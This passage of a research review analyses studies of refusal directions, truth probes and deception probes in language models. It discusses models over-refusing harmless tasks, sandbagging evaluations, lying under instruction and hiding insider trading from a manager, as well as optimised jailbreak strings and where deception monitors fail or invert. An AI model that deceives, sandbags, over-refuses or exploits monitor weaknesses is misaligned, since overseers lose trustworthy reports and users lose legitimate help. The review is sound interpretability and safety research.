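They therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer. A search with this condition still found several directions that affected refusal more than random ones did, though each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of them at once prevented more refusals, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means from different layers gave no such improvement.

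This is better evidence for multiple mechanisms than low cosines are, because directions that all affected one mechanism should add little to each other. However, the search enforced independence only at the last token and only for harmful requests, so the directions might interact for other inputs. The search also trained all the directions on the same target replies, and Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

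### Refusing harmless requests

If a refusal direction represented only refusal, it should look similar whether the refused requests are harmful or harmless. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, using Llama-3.1-8B and tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. A model over-refuses if, for example, it declines to say whether "How to kill a person?" has a positive or negative tone.

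The over-refusal direction was the average activation for refused harmless requests minus the average for answered harmless ones. A second direction was computed the same way for refused harmful requests. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17. The over-refusal direction also differed from task to task. In the middle layers, requests clustered mainly by task, and refused harmless requests stayed within their task's cluster instead of moving towards the harmful requests.

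Removing the harmful-refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but reduced over-refusal by less. Steering separately for each task eliminated over-refusal with less disruption to refusals of harmful requests. Over-refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on the task in a way that one general direction can't capture.

Maskey and colleagues also conclude that over-refusal occupies more dimensions than harmful refusal, because it took more directions to account for 80% of the variation in the over-refused requests' activations. That comparison is weaker because the over-refused requests came from several tasks, while the harmful ones were mostly direct instructions or requests to rephrase something. Differences between tasks would add dimensions regardless of how the model represents refusal. The narrow range of tasks among the harmful requests also limits the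 claim that harmful refusals share one direction across tasks.

Joad and colleagues found an even lower cosine, about 0.10, between the same two contrasts in Gemma. Both contrasts compare refused requests with answered ones, so they should have been similar if the usual direction mostly represented refusal. The low cosine suggests that the usual direction mostly represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests, even though they measured it in the template just before the reply.

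That is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless requests resemble refused harmful ones at the end of the template. With a cosine of 0.10, refusal would have to move harmless activations more than five times the distance between the reference groups for the average refused harmless request to be closer to the harmful ones. The studies used different models, which might explain the disagreement. Until someone repeats both tests in one model, it is not safe to assume that models generally represent harm before the template and refusal after it.

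### What happens when the text around a request changes

When Arditi and colleagues tested their direction, the results depended heavily on the text before the request. In a further experiment with 159 harmful requests, they removed the direction and measured how often each model gave a harmful reply, with and without its default system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message).

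| Model | Harmful replies with system prompt | Harmful replies without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 23% | 80% |
| Llama-2 13B | 7% | 61% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4% | 63% |
| Qwen 7B | 79% | 75% |
| Qwen 14B | 84% | 75% |
| Qwen 72B | 78% | 79% |

Without the system prompt, the Llama-2 models needed the direction to refuse most of the requests. With it, they mostly avoided harmful replies to the same requests even after the direction was removed. The Llama-2 system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its content alone did not explain the difference from Qwen. A direction can therefore be necessary for refusal in one context and largely unnecessary in another. Shafran and Geva similarly found that the same steering push could have a large effect in one context and almost none in another.

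Text added after a request can also change the score along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues added an optimised string of characters to 128 harmful requests that a small Qwen model normally refused. The score fell to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the added string. The requests were still harmful, so a low score did not mean that a request was safe. The researchers tested only one such string in one model.

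Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness signal persisted through some changes of this kind. For several types of jailbreak, it stayed high while the refusal signal was low. They built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on requests that the model had failed to refuse. In Qwen2, it caught 75% of those disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for the classifier Llama Guard 3. Persuasion is a realistic form of rewording, so this is the most direct evidence here that a harm direction can persist when a change in wording gets a request past refusal. The test included only successful jailbreaks, though, so the figure may not apply to persuasive requests in general.

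The evidence on separate kinds of refusal is less direct. Joad and colleagues got cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 by drawing new requests, not by rewording old ones. When they compared a direction from their large training pool with one from XSTest, the average cosine fell to 0.70. With the ordinary requests held fixed, the directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, so changing the dataset moved the direction more than switching between those two kinds of harm did. Differences in content, phrasing and ordinary requests could all have contributed to the shift between datasets.

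They did have a language model rewrite requests in one experiment, but to change the kind of refusal each request invited while keeping its subject. They rebuilt one direction from safety requests rewritten as demands on the tested model's abilities. Steering along it raised the number of refusals citing the model's abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. For five other rewrites, the number of refusals giving the intended reason changed by between −3 and +7, which could be chance. They compared these results with the unsteered model, not with steering along the original direction, so even the large increase may not be entirely due to the rewriting.

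A test of rewording would keep the reason for refusal the same, change the phrasing, and check whether removing each direction still mainly affected its own kind of refusal.

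## Whether true and false statements stay separable under new wording and instructions

Truth is easier to test under rewording than refusal, because a misspelled version of "Paris is in France" is as true as the original, while whether a model refuses can change with the phrasing. If a direction tracked which statements a model represents as true, a monitor could use it to detect deception by flagging outputs that contradict it. The direction would need to keep separating true from false statements when they contain typos or the word "not", and when the model is instructed to lie.

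### Why a false statement is not yet a lie

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it to be false. Marks and Tegmark also distinguish truth from compliance with instructions. If a user asks for an incorrect answer and the model writes that Paris is in Egypt, it has followed an instruction. Some deception, such as an insincere "I like that plan", contains no false factual claim.

A model's beliefs are hard to identify when it is playing a role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. They checked this consistency by sampling five answers to each question. By that rule, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth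 is flat, even if the user asked for the role play. They chose the rule because the user sees the same falsehood either way.

Many detectors are built from true and false statements anyway, because researchers can write and label thousands of them without having to catch a model lying. There is also some reason to expect a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict the text that followed.

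### The dispute over the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark found good evidence for a shared truth direction in the larger Llama 2 models. Probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean, though the two kinds of statement have little in common. But Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that some earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not".

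One explanation is that such probes detect whether two things are associated. Paris and France are associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true. A probe that tracks this association will therefore rank false negated statements above true ones.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that two directions are at work. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, give their formula for an activation:

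x ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a polarity direction that reverses when the statement contains "not".

The gap between true and false statements is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A difference in means fitted to affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. Along it, the gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to

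(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

On negated statements, the probe ranks true ones above false ones if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if they are equally long, and ranks false ones above true ones if t_P is longer. Fitting it to equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves only t_G.

All three outcomes seem to occur at different depths of the same model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. The two directions explained about the same amount at layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had analysed. By the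 middle layers, the general direction dominated, and probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. The two-dimensional picture may therefore describe a stage in the model's processing rather than its final representation.

Further training can have a similar effect. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied probes trained on simple statements to negated ones in two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. False statements scored higher than true ones on average, by 1.28 and 1.43 standard deviations, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16 if the scores are normally distributed. After supervised fine-tuning, true statements scored higher, by 0.69 and 3.05 standard deviations, or AUROCs of about 0.69 and 0.98 under the same assumption. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also suggests that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe,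 although it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

### Typos, odd word order and translation

These studies mostly used tidy sentences built from templates. Haller and colleagues tested messier text on ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One of their four datasets, True-False, contains plain statements about subjects such as cities and animals. For the other three, MMLU (exam questions), OpenBookQA (questions that need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA, they joined each question to one candidate answer.

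They used three methods to measure how well true and false statements separate. The first two were a linear probe and a small neural network, both applied to the last token. In the third, called P(True), they showed the model six worked examples, asked whether the statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

The changes included one to five typos per text and stray punctuation at intervals of 5 to 25 characters, along with the Yoda word order, negation and translation described earlier. The probes were refitted on each changed version. On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B. Before any changes, the neural network's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 across the four datasets.

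For each model and dataset, they then calculated the slope of AUROC against perplexity. A negative slope means that separation gets worse as text gets more unusual. The table gives the slopes for Llama-3.1-8B from the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the two probes' slopes on True-False. The MMLU figures cover 11 of its topics.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Neural network | P(True) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
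| True-False | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation, which cannot be lower than −1. The slopes must be on some other scale, so they are better evidence of the direction of the decline than of its size.

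For the neural network, 38 of the 40 slopes were negative, and the two exceptions, both for Gemma on MMLU, were no larger than their standard errors. On True-False, the slopes ranged from −0.07 for the smaller Gemma model to −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

That range probably exaggerates the differences between models. The smaller Gemma model looks the most robust, but its linear probe had a slope of exactly 0.00 on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00. A probe that never rose above chance would give the same result. Haller and colleagues similarly left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes because its AUROC started at only 0.59 and could not fall much further. At the other extreme, a large model may assign misspelled text a lower perplexity than a small one does, so the same loss of AUROC would occur over a narrower range of perplexity and give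 a steeper slope.

Robustness varied by subject. With the neural network on Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was −2.04 for high school world history and −0.57 for sociology. The history questions were about ten times as long as the sociology questions, so length might explain much of the difference. Familiarity does not seem to explain it, because topics that started with low perplexity were not reliably more robust.

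### What refitting rules out

Haller and colleagues refitted their probes, so the declines mean that the classes became harder to separate at the layer and token the probes read. The information may still have been in the model.

Haller and colleagues chose each probe's layer using the original text and kept it for the changed versions, so even a refitted probe would miss a signal that had moved to another layer. They also always read the last token. David and colleagues found that a typo strongly disturbs its own token and the next few, and inserting punctuation every five characters always causes a disturbance near the end. Some of the decline may therefore come from disturbance at the token the probe reads. Haller and colleagues could check both possibilities by choosing the layer separately for each version and adding a clean passage after every statement.

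Translation lowered AUROC noticeably without making the text much more unusual, so this drop is harder to explain as noise. Machine-translation errors that changed a statement's meaning could have contributed to it.

Negation was the only change that left both probes' AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B about the same, but this doesn't establish Haller and colleagues' conclusion that truth representations are robust to negation. According to the polarity formula, the direction refitted on negated statements alone is t_G − t_P, which separates true from false even if t_G is zero. If a model represented only whether Paris and France go together, the refitted probe would learn that a negated statement is true when they don't. The same ambiguity arose in the two base models above, where probes decoded the truth of negated statements perfectly, but a probe trained on simple statements ranked them backwards.

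Mixing affirmative and negated statements gives a better test. Association between the terms then predicts truth in the affirmative statements and falsehood in the negated ones, so a linear probe can succeed on both only if the model has already combined the fact with the "not".

### Whether the model still understands the text

If heavy typos make a sentence unintelligible to a model, the model cannot represent whether the sentence is true. A drop in AUROC on such sentences then reflects poor comprehension and provides little evidence about truth directions.

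Haller and colleagues addressed part of this worry by keeping only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. AUROC fell at least as fast on these questions as on the full set: over all MMLU topics, the neural network's slope was −0.67 for the subset and −0.53 for the full set. But the model had answered the questions in their original wording, which shows that it had learned the facts but doesn't show that it could still process the questions after the changes.

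P(True) is more informative because it directly tests the model's judgement of the changed text. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell somewhat faster on True-False than the probes did, as expected if the model was losing the meaning. In the 70-billion-parameter model it fell much more slowly, with a slope of −0.37 compared with −0.98 for the linear probe and −1.53 for the neural network. That model could apparently still judge statements that its probes separated poorly, so a loss of comprehension probably doesn't fully explain the probes' decline. The probes may have missed the information because the model had not been prompted to judge the statement.

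A cleaner test would be to have the model correct each damaged statement and measure AUROC only on those it restores. If AUROC still fell, poor comprehension would no longer be a good explanation.

### Asking the model to judge, or to lie

Instructions can change the direction that separates true from false statements, even when the statements stay the same. Poulis and colleagues trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements preceded by the question, "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Directions from differently worded questions were close to each other, so the request to judge seems to matter more than its phrasing. Changing the final punctuation mark did not explain the result.

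Asking for a judgement in the prompt also helped some probes transfer. Probes trained on two-step sums, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city statements with this request, but transferred only weakly without it. No instruction made probes transfer well to the harder tasks. For example, a probe trained on counting two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counting five, although a probe trained on counting five reached 0.82.

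Long and colleagues told models to assess statements incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B's answers to affirmative statements matched the facts 97% of the time under a neutral instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Probes could still predict the answer the instruction called for, most accurately around layer 14. Long and colleagues take this as a sign that the factual signal survives and later layers switch the answer.

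The experiment cannot establish that, because it used a separately trained probe for each instruction. Under the deceptive instruction, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a truth direction with its sign reversed would predict the answer perfectly, as would a direction for the answer itself.

They also compared average feature activity under truthful and deceptive instructions, and found the largest shifts in layers 10 to 16. Each average covers true and false statements together, so most of what depends on a statement's truth cancels out. The shifts may largely reflect words such as "dishonest" in the prompt.

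### When truth and the expected answer share a label

The same ambiguity affects probes trained only on honest behaviour. Jayabahu analysed it in September 2026 using the game described earlier, in which a model should report a secret number truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The table shows the four possible cases, and its last column gives the score from a hypothetical probe that adds one point if the number is 1 and three points if the model should answer "1".

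| Listener | Secret number | Is "the number is 1" true? | Should the model say it? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 0 | No | No | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Rival | 0 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Rival | 1 | Yes | No | 1 |

In the two ally rows, "the statement is true" and "the model should say it" have the same labels, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe fitted to those rows could track the truth, the expected answer or any mixture of the two, and more ally trials would not help tell these possibilities apart. The probe here classifies every ally trial correctly. On rival trials, it gives false statements a score of 3 and true statements a score of 1, so its AUROC is 0 for truth and 1 for the expected answer.

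The two AUROCs on rival trials always add up to 1, because every pair ordered correctly for one label is ordered wrongly for the other. An AUROC near 0 may therefore show only that the probe follows the answer.

The arithmetic is the same as for negation, with "rival" in place of "not". A mixture works for both listeners if it gives more weight to truth than to the answer, but its results are reversed for the rival if it gives more weight to the answer.

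Ordinary truth probes can also confuse truth with compliance. Chat models learn to answer truthfully, so a true answer is usually also a compliant one. von Klinski and colleagues separated the two using sums such as 7 + 6, which the model had to answer in square brackets. They compared the probe's scores for "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A standard probe trained on affirmative and negated facts had an AUROC of 0.070 in Llama-3.3-70B, meaning it nearly always scored the wrong but compliant answer as more truthful.

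### The layers where the probe inverts

Negation disrupts probes in early layers, while instructions to deceive disrupted them in later layers in Jayabahu's models. In one training run, the 42-layer Gemma model lied to every rival. A probe fitted to the ally trials ranked the rival trials correctly in the middle layers, but its AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27 and 0.000 from layer 29 onwards. In a 32-layer Llama model, the same kind of probe was perfect only at layers 10 to 13, and its AUROC was 0.000 at layers 18 to 21.

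A probe fitted to ally and rival trials together reached 1.000 by layer 4 in the Gemma model and stayed there, so late layers still encoded the number even though the other probe ranked it backwards. The other probe probably did so because late layers prepare the answer, which makes the answer more prominent in the direction that separates honest trials.

To test whether this probe only detected a copy of the number in the prompt, Jayabahu built a version of the task in which the model had to work out the number by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe fitted to both listeners was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, so it wasn't just detecting a word in the prompt. When Jayabahu fitted such a probe to two of this version's four wordings and froze it, its AUROC on the other two was 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onward. This is direct evidence that a truth direction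 can transfer to new wordings, although every wording required the same kind of comparison and no model lied reliably on this version.

Although the direction from both listeners was readable, steering along it changed at most 2 in 1,000 of the lying Gemma model's answers to truthful ones. Stronger steering had more effect in a Qwen model, but Jayabahu could not tell whether it made the model answer truthfully again or just made it favour one answer.

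### Making the two labels disagree

Jayabahu mainly recommends fitting truth probes on honest and deceptive cases together, so that truth and the expected answer have different labels. The answer code should also vary from trial to trial. If "K" sometimes means 0 and sometimes 1, a probe cannot succeed by predicting the letter.

Researchers should also measure a model's lie rate separately for each true value. Two of Jayabahu's models always gave rivals the same answer, whichever of the two numbers was true, so they appeared to lie about half the time. The ally-only probes for these two models did not invert, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

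Reporting frozen and refitted probes side by side also guards against wrongly concluding that wording alone can invert the model's representation of truth. Across 14 versions of the instruction to deceive, probes refitted on ally trials had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while one frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Most of the apparent instability came from refitting on ambiguous labels. But frozen probes can fail too. In one model, a frozen probe from the original game fell to 0.282 on the queue task, while a refitted one reached 1.000.

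Mixed fitting needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. Von Klinski and colleagues found a partial workaround. They instructed the model to answer yes-or-no questions incorrectly, filled in both possible answers themselves, and labelled each as factually right or wrong. The probe trained on these examples and on ordinary facts had an AUROC of 1.000 on the bracket test.

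That test closely matches what the researchers had changed in the training data, so the role-play results are more informative. They placed true and false answers after the same character's instructions, so the label could not be inferred from the prompt. The new probe's AUROC was 0.976 in Llama-3.3-70B. A similar probe trained without the deliberately wrong answers reached 0.885, and the standard probe, trained on the same facts as bare sentences instead of chat replies, reached only 0.607. The difference in format alone may therefore have lowered AUROC more than the confusion between truth and compliance did, although the two older probes also differed in which tokens they read.

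*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a prompt that tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the expected statement is the false one. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly with this prompt. A probe trained on all the types of truth and lying together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. So a single direction can cover many conditions, at least when its training data includes examples of each.

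## Whether different kinds of deception share a direction

A deception monitor will be used on kinds of deception that its developers never labelled. A model might lie because a user told it to, hide its own misconduct or fail a test on purpose. If these share a direction, a probe fitted to one could detect the others. If they don't, a probe could be almost perfect on the labelled kinds but useless, or even misleading, on the rest.

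### Four kinds of deception and their labels

A lie is a statement that the model believes to be false. Strategic deception is broader and means misleading someone to reach a goal, which a model can do even with true statements. A model sandbags when it deliberately performs worse than it could. In role-play, the model speaks as a character, whose claims may be false.

| Kind | Example | Usual way of labelling it |
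| --- | --- | --- |
| Lie | Told to lie, a model names the wrong capital of France | Keep only questions the model answers correctly without the instruction |
| Strategic deception | A trading agent hides from its manager that it used an inside tip | A judge model reads the reply, and researchers drop ambiguous cases |
| Sandbagging | A chess model picks a worse move after reading that a high rating will get it deleted | Compare the move with its choice without the threat |
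| Role-play | A model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat | Compare the reply with what the model says as an ordinary assistant |

The deception labels in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) are unreliable. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. They asked each question neutrally and then under pressure, and looked for contradictions between the answers. When GPT-5 rechecked the cases with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. Some of the contradictions were probably noise, since a user's hint can change an uncertain answer in either direction. The researchers are least sure of their role-play labels, because a model playing a company spokesperson may represent "my character would deny this" rather than "I am lying".

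### An early success on a large model

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with two simple datasets. One paired factual statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The other contained short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. The researchers then tested the probes on more realistic deception, including hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations.

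The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. It caught 95–99% of deceptive replies when the cut-off was set for 1% false alarms on ordinary chat. This looks like good evidence for a shared direction, since the training data contained neither insider trading nor sandbagging, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance too weak for a robust defence.

The probe's catch rate was probably too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average token score. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play replies, down from 96%.

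Short replies could explain such a large effect. Suppose that, of 100 harmless replies, 98 have 200 tokens each and two have five, and only the two short ones score high. They make up 2% of the replies but 0.05% of the tokens, so a cut-off set to flag 1% of tokens could flag both replies. The AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so the correction leaves it unchanged.

### New styles and new kinds of deception

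Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean text, but their performance collapsed when Kumar changed the style of the text in eight ways.

Training the probes on several styles largely fixed this. Their average AUROC on styles left out of training was 0.979 to 0.983 in the models with 4 and 27 billion parameters, so the original probes had missed a signal that persisted across styles. With the varied training data, larger models also no longer seemed more fragile, so that pattern had come from the original training data rather than the models' size.

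Kumar separately tested whether probes trained on one domain of deception work on another. They transferred poorly, and a mismatch between the best layers for each domain did not explain why. A probe's success on new styles of the same kind of deception is therefore weak evidence that it will work on other kinds.

Kumar also rejects the idea of a single deception direction, because one direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. But this result may not rule out a single direction, because a linear probe computes one weighted sum and so always scores text along one direction, no matter how many components it combines.

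For example, suppose deception raises each of 16 independent components by one standard deviation. Each component alone has an AUROC of 0.76. The average sum of the components is 16 higher for deceptive text than for honest text, with a standard deviation of √16 = 4, so the sum has an AUROC of 0.998. Because the sum is itself a direction, results like Kumar's don't rule out a single direction that separates deceptive from honest text. They could mean that the signal is spread thinly over many components.

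One kind of deception can be detected along many directions. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe on arguments for wrong answers, removed its direction and trained another. They found about 20 usable directions in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. A probe trained on one kind of deception may therefore easily pick up a direction that other kinds don't share.

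### Transfer from one kind of lie to another

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a benchmark of lies that differ in their subject and in the model's reason for telling them. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used four of its datasets to test probes on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained the probes on other examples, including 1,000 from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression probes at two depths in the model. The last column is for probes trained and tested within the same dataset.

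| The lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model makes a false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| It denies knowing the user's gender, which it was trained to assume | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| It picks a wrong answer to a question about hazardous knowledge | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| It denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

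The last column suggests that probes can detect most of these lies, so the failures come from the transfer. The comparison is inexact because the probes in that column were applied to a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive, while the transferred probes averaged over the response itself.

Incorrect labels may explain the lower ceiling for wrong answers to hazardous questions. When Cooney and colleagues checked this dataset for Llama-3.3-70B, an automated reviewer disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77 on this dataset.

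Training a probe on more kinds of lie did not reliably improve it. Moustafa and colleagues compared probes trained on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or all three. The best probe depended on the test dataset and the layer, and it was never the one trained on all three.

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, which gives a detector far more freedom than fitting a probe to fixed activations. Training on half of the kinds of lie raised the AUROC on those kinds from 0.60 to 0.95, but the AUROC on the other half was only about 0.70–0.75. A detector trained on false denials of the ability to work with ASCII art did transfer to chess sandbagging. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play, and those trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging.

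This experiment can't show whether the lies share a direction, because fine-tuning changes the model. But it does make the simplest explanation for the probes' poor results less convincing, which is that a linear classifier is too limited to find what the kinds of lies have in common.

Probes also transferred poorly in a test posted on a public forum. The test applied Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' approach to five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of their datasets: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. Probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 on the other datasets.

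The results behind that average varied widely between pairs of datasets. Probes trained on role-play had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, and the other 25 results averaged 0.52. The small models were also processing replies written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so the test measured how they represent another model's deception, which may differ from how they represent their own.

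### Why a score far below 0.5 means a reversed signal

An AUROC of 0.157 looks like a probe that has found nothing, but such a probe would score close to 0.5. If scores are unrelated to the labels, the standard deviation of AUROC is about

√( (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀) )

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of deceptive and honest examples. The sandbagging dataset had 420 and 512, which gives 0.019. The result is therefore about 18 standard deviations below 0.5. The probe separates the two groups well but puts them in the wrong order, and multiplying every score by −1 would raise its AUROC to 0.843.

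Without labelled examples, a developer could not tell that the scores for an unfamiliar kind of deception were in the wrong order and needed reversing. Reversing the scores would also make the probe fail on role-play.

Moustafa and colleagues interpret their lowest scores as a sign that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the two kinds of deception share a direction that the probe did not isolate. Suppose deceptive replies differ from honest ones by (4, 3) in role-play and by (1, −3) in sandbagging. A probe fitted to role-play points along (0.8, 0.6). On sandbagging, the gap along it is 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1, so the probe scores deceptive replies lower than honest ones. But the first number is higher for deceptive replies of both kinds, so a probe that used only that number would work on both.

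The second number could measure something unrelated to deception, such as how cautious a reply sounds. A false denial of hazardous knowledge resembles a refusal, so a probe that associates caution with honesty would label it honest. Format could also explain the sandbagging result, since the role-play replies are free dialogue and the sandbagging ones answer multiple-choice questions. Even the smallest model in the forum test separated honest from deceptive sandbagging replies almost perfectly when trained on them, which suggests an easy surface cue was available.

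### Looking for the part that transfers

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for a shared part of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained probes on role-play and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading tasks. In one insider-trading task the model writes a report, and in the other it has to confirm its account.

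Yoo and Skapars's ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the forum test for the same model and pair of datasets. Both probes used logistic regression on activations averaged over the reply. However, the forum test used a layer about a quarter of the way through the model, while Yoo and Skapars used one near the middle and rescaled the activations first. The reversal may therefore result from the particular layer and procedure rather than a fixed relationship between role-play and sandbagging.

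They then found the 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They added one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the result on the new task. This choice used labels from the new task, but the probe's weights always came from role-play.

| Probe trained on role-play | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
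| --- | --- | --- |
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |

With 8 to 15 components chosen this way, the probes did nearly as well as ones trained on the new task. So role-play and sandbagging share some features in this model, and the ordinary probe mixes these with others that don't transfer.

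Since a developer wouldn't have labels for the new task, Yoo and Skapars also asked a language model to describe each component from examples and rate how well it would generalise. Keeping the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap for the insider-trading report, but only 25% for sandbagging. The confirmation task was uninformative because the ordinary probe already reached 0.874.

The search chose mostly different components for each task, so these results don't establish one subspace for deception in general. It chose 13, 7 and 14 components for the three tasks, and only five components were chosen for more than one task. If selections of those sizes were drawn at random from 100 components, about 3.5 components would appear in more than one. Role-play may therefore share one set of features with insider trading and another with sandbagging.

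### Role-play and obedience

In role-play, a probe can easily detect the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself, because a deceptive character usually comes with its own instructions. von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes and one of their own for this problem. The table gives results for five of the nine on Llama-3.3-70B. In the second column, true answers come after a plain assistant prompt and false ones come after the character's prompt. In the third, both come after the character's prompt. The last column gives results for the bracket test described earlier, in which the wrong answer obeys a formatting instruction and the right one breaks it.

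| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Wrong answer obeys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

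The first two rows are reconstructions of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes. Their scores fell when the prompt no longer revealed the answer, and the probe trained on explicit instructions scored slightly below chance. The score of the probe in the fourth row barely changed, presumably because its training data already paired true and false replies to the same prompt. But this probe still failed badly when the wrong answer was the one that followed the instructions.

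The last row is the probe described earlier, which von Klinski and colleagues trained on deliberately wrong answers. In those examples, the wrong answer was both the obedient one and the more likely one, with the models giving it more than 99% of the probability. The probe's AUROC on role-play stayed at 0.900 or above in all three models they tested.

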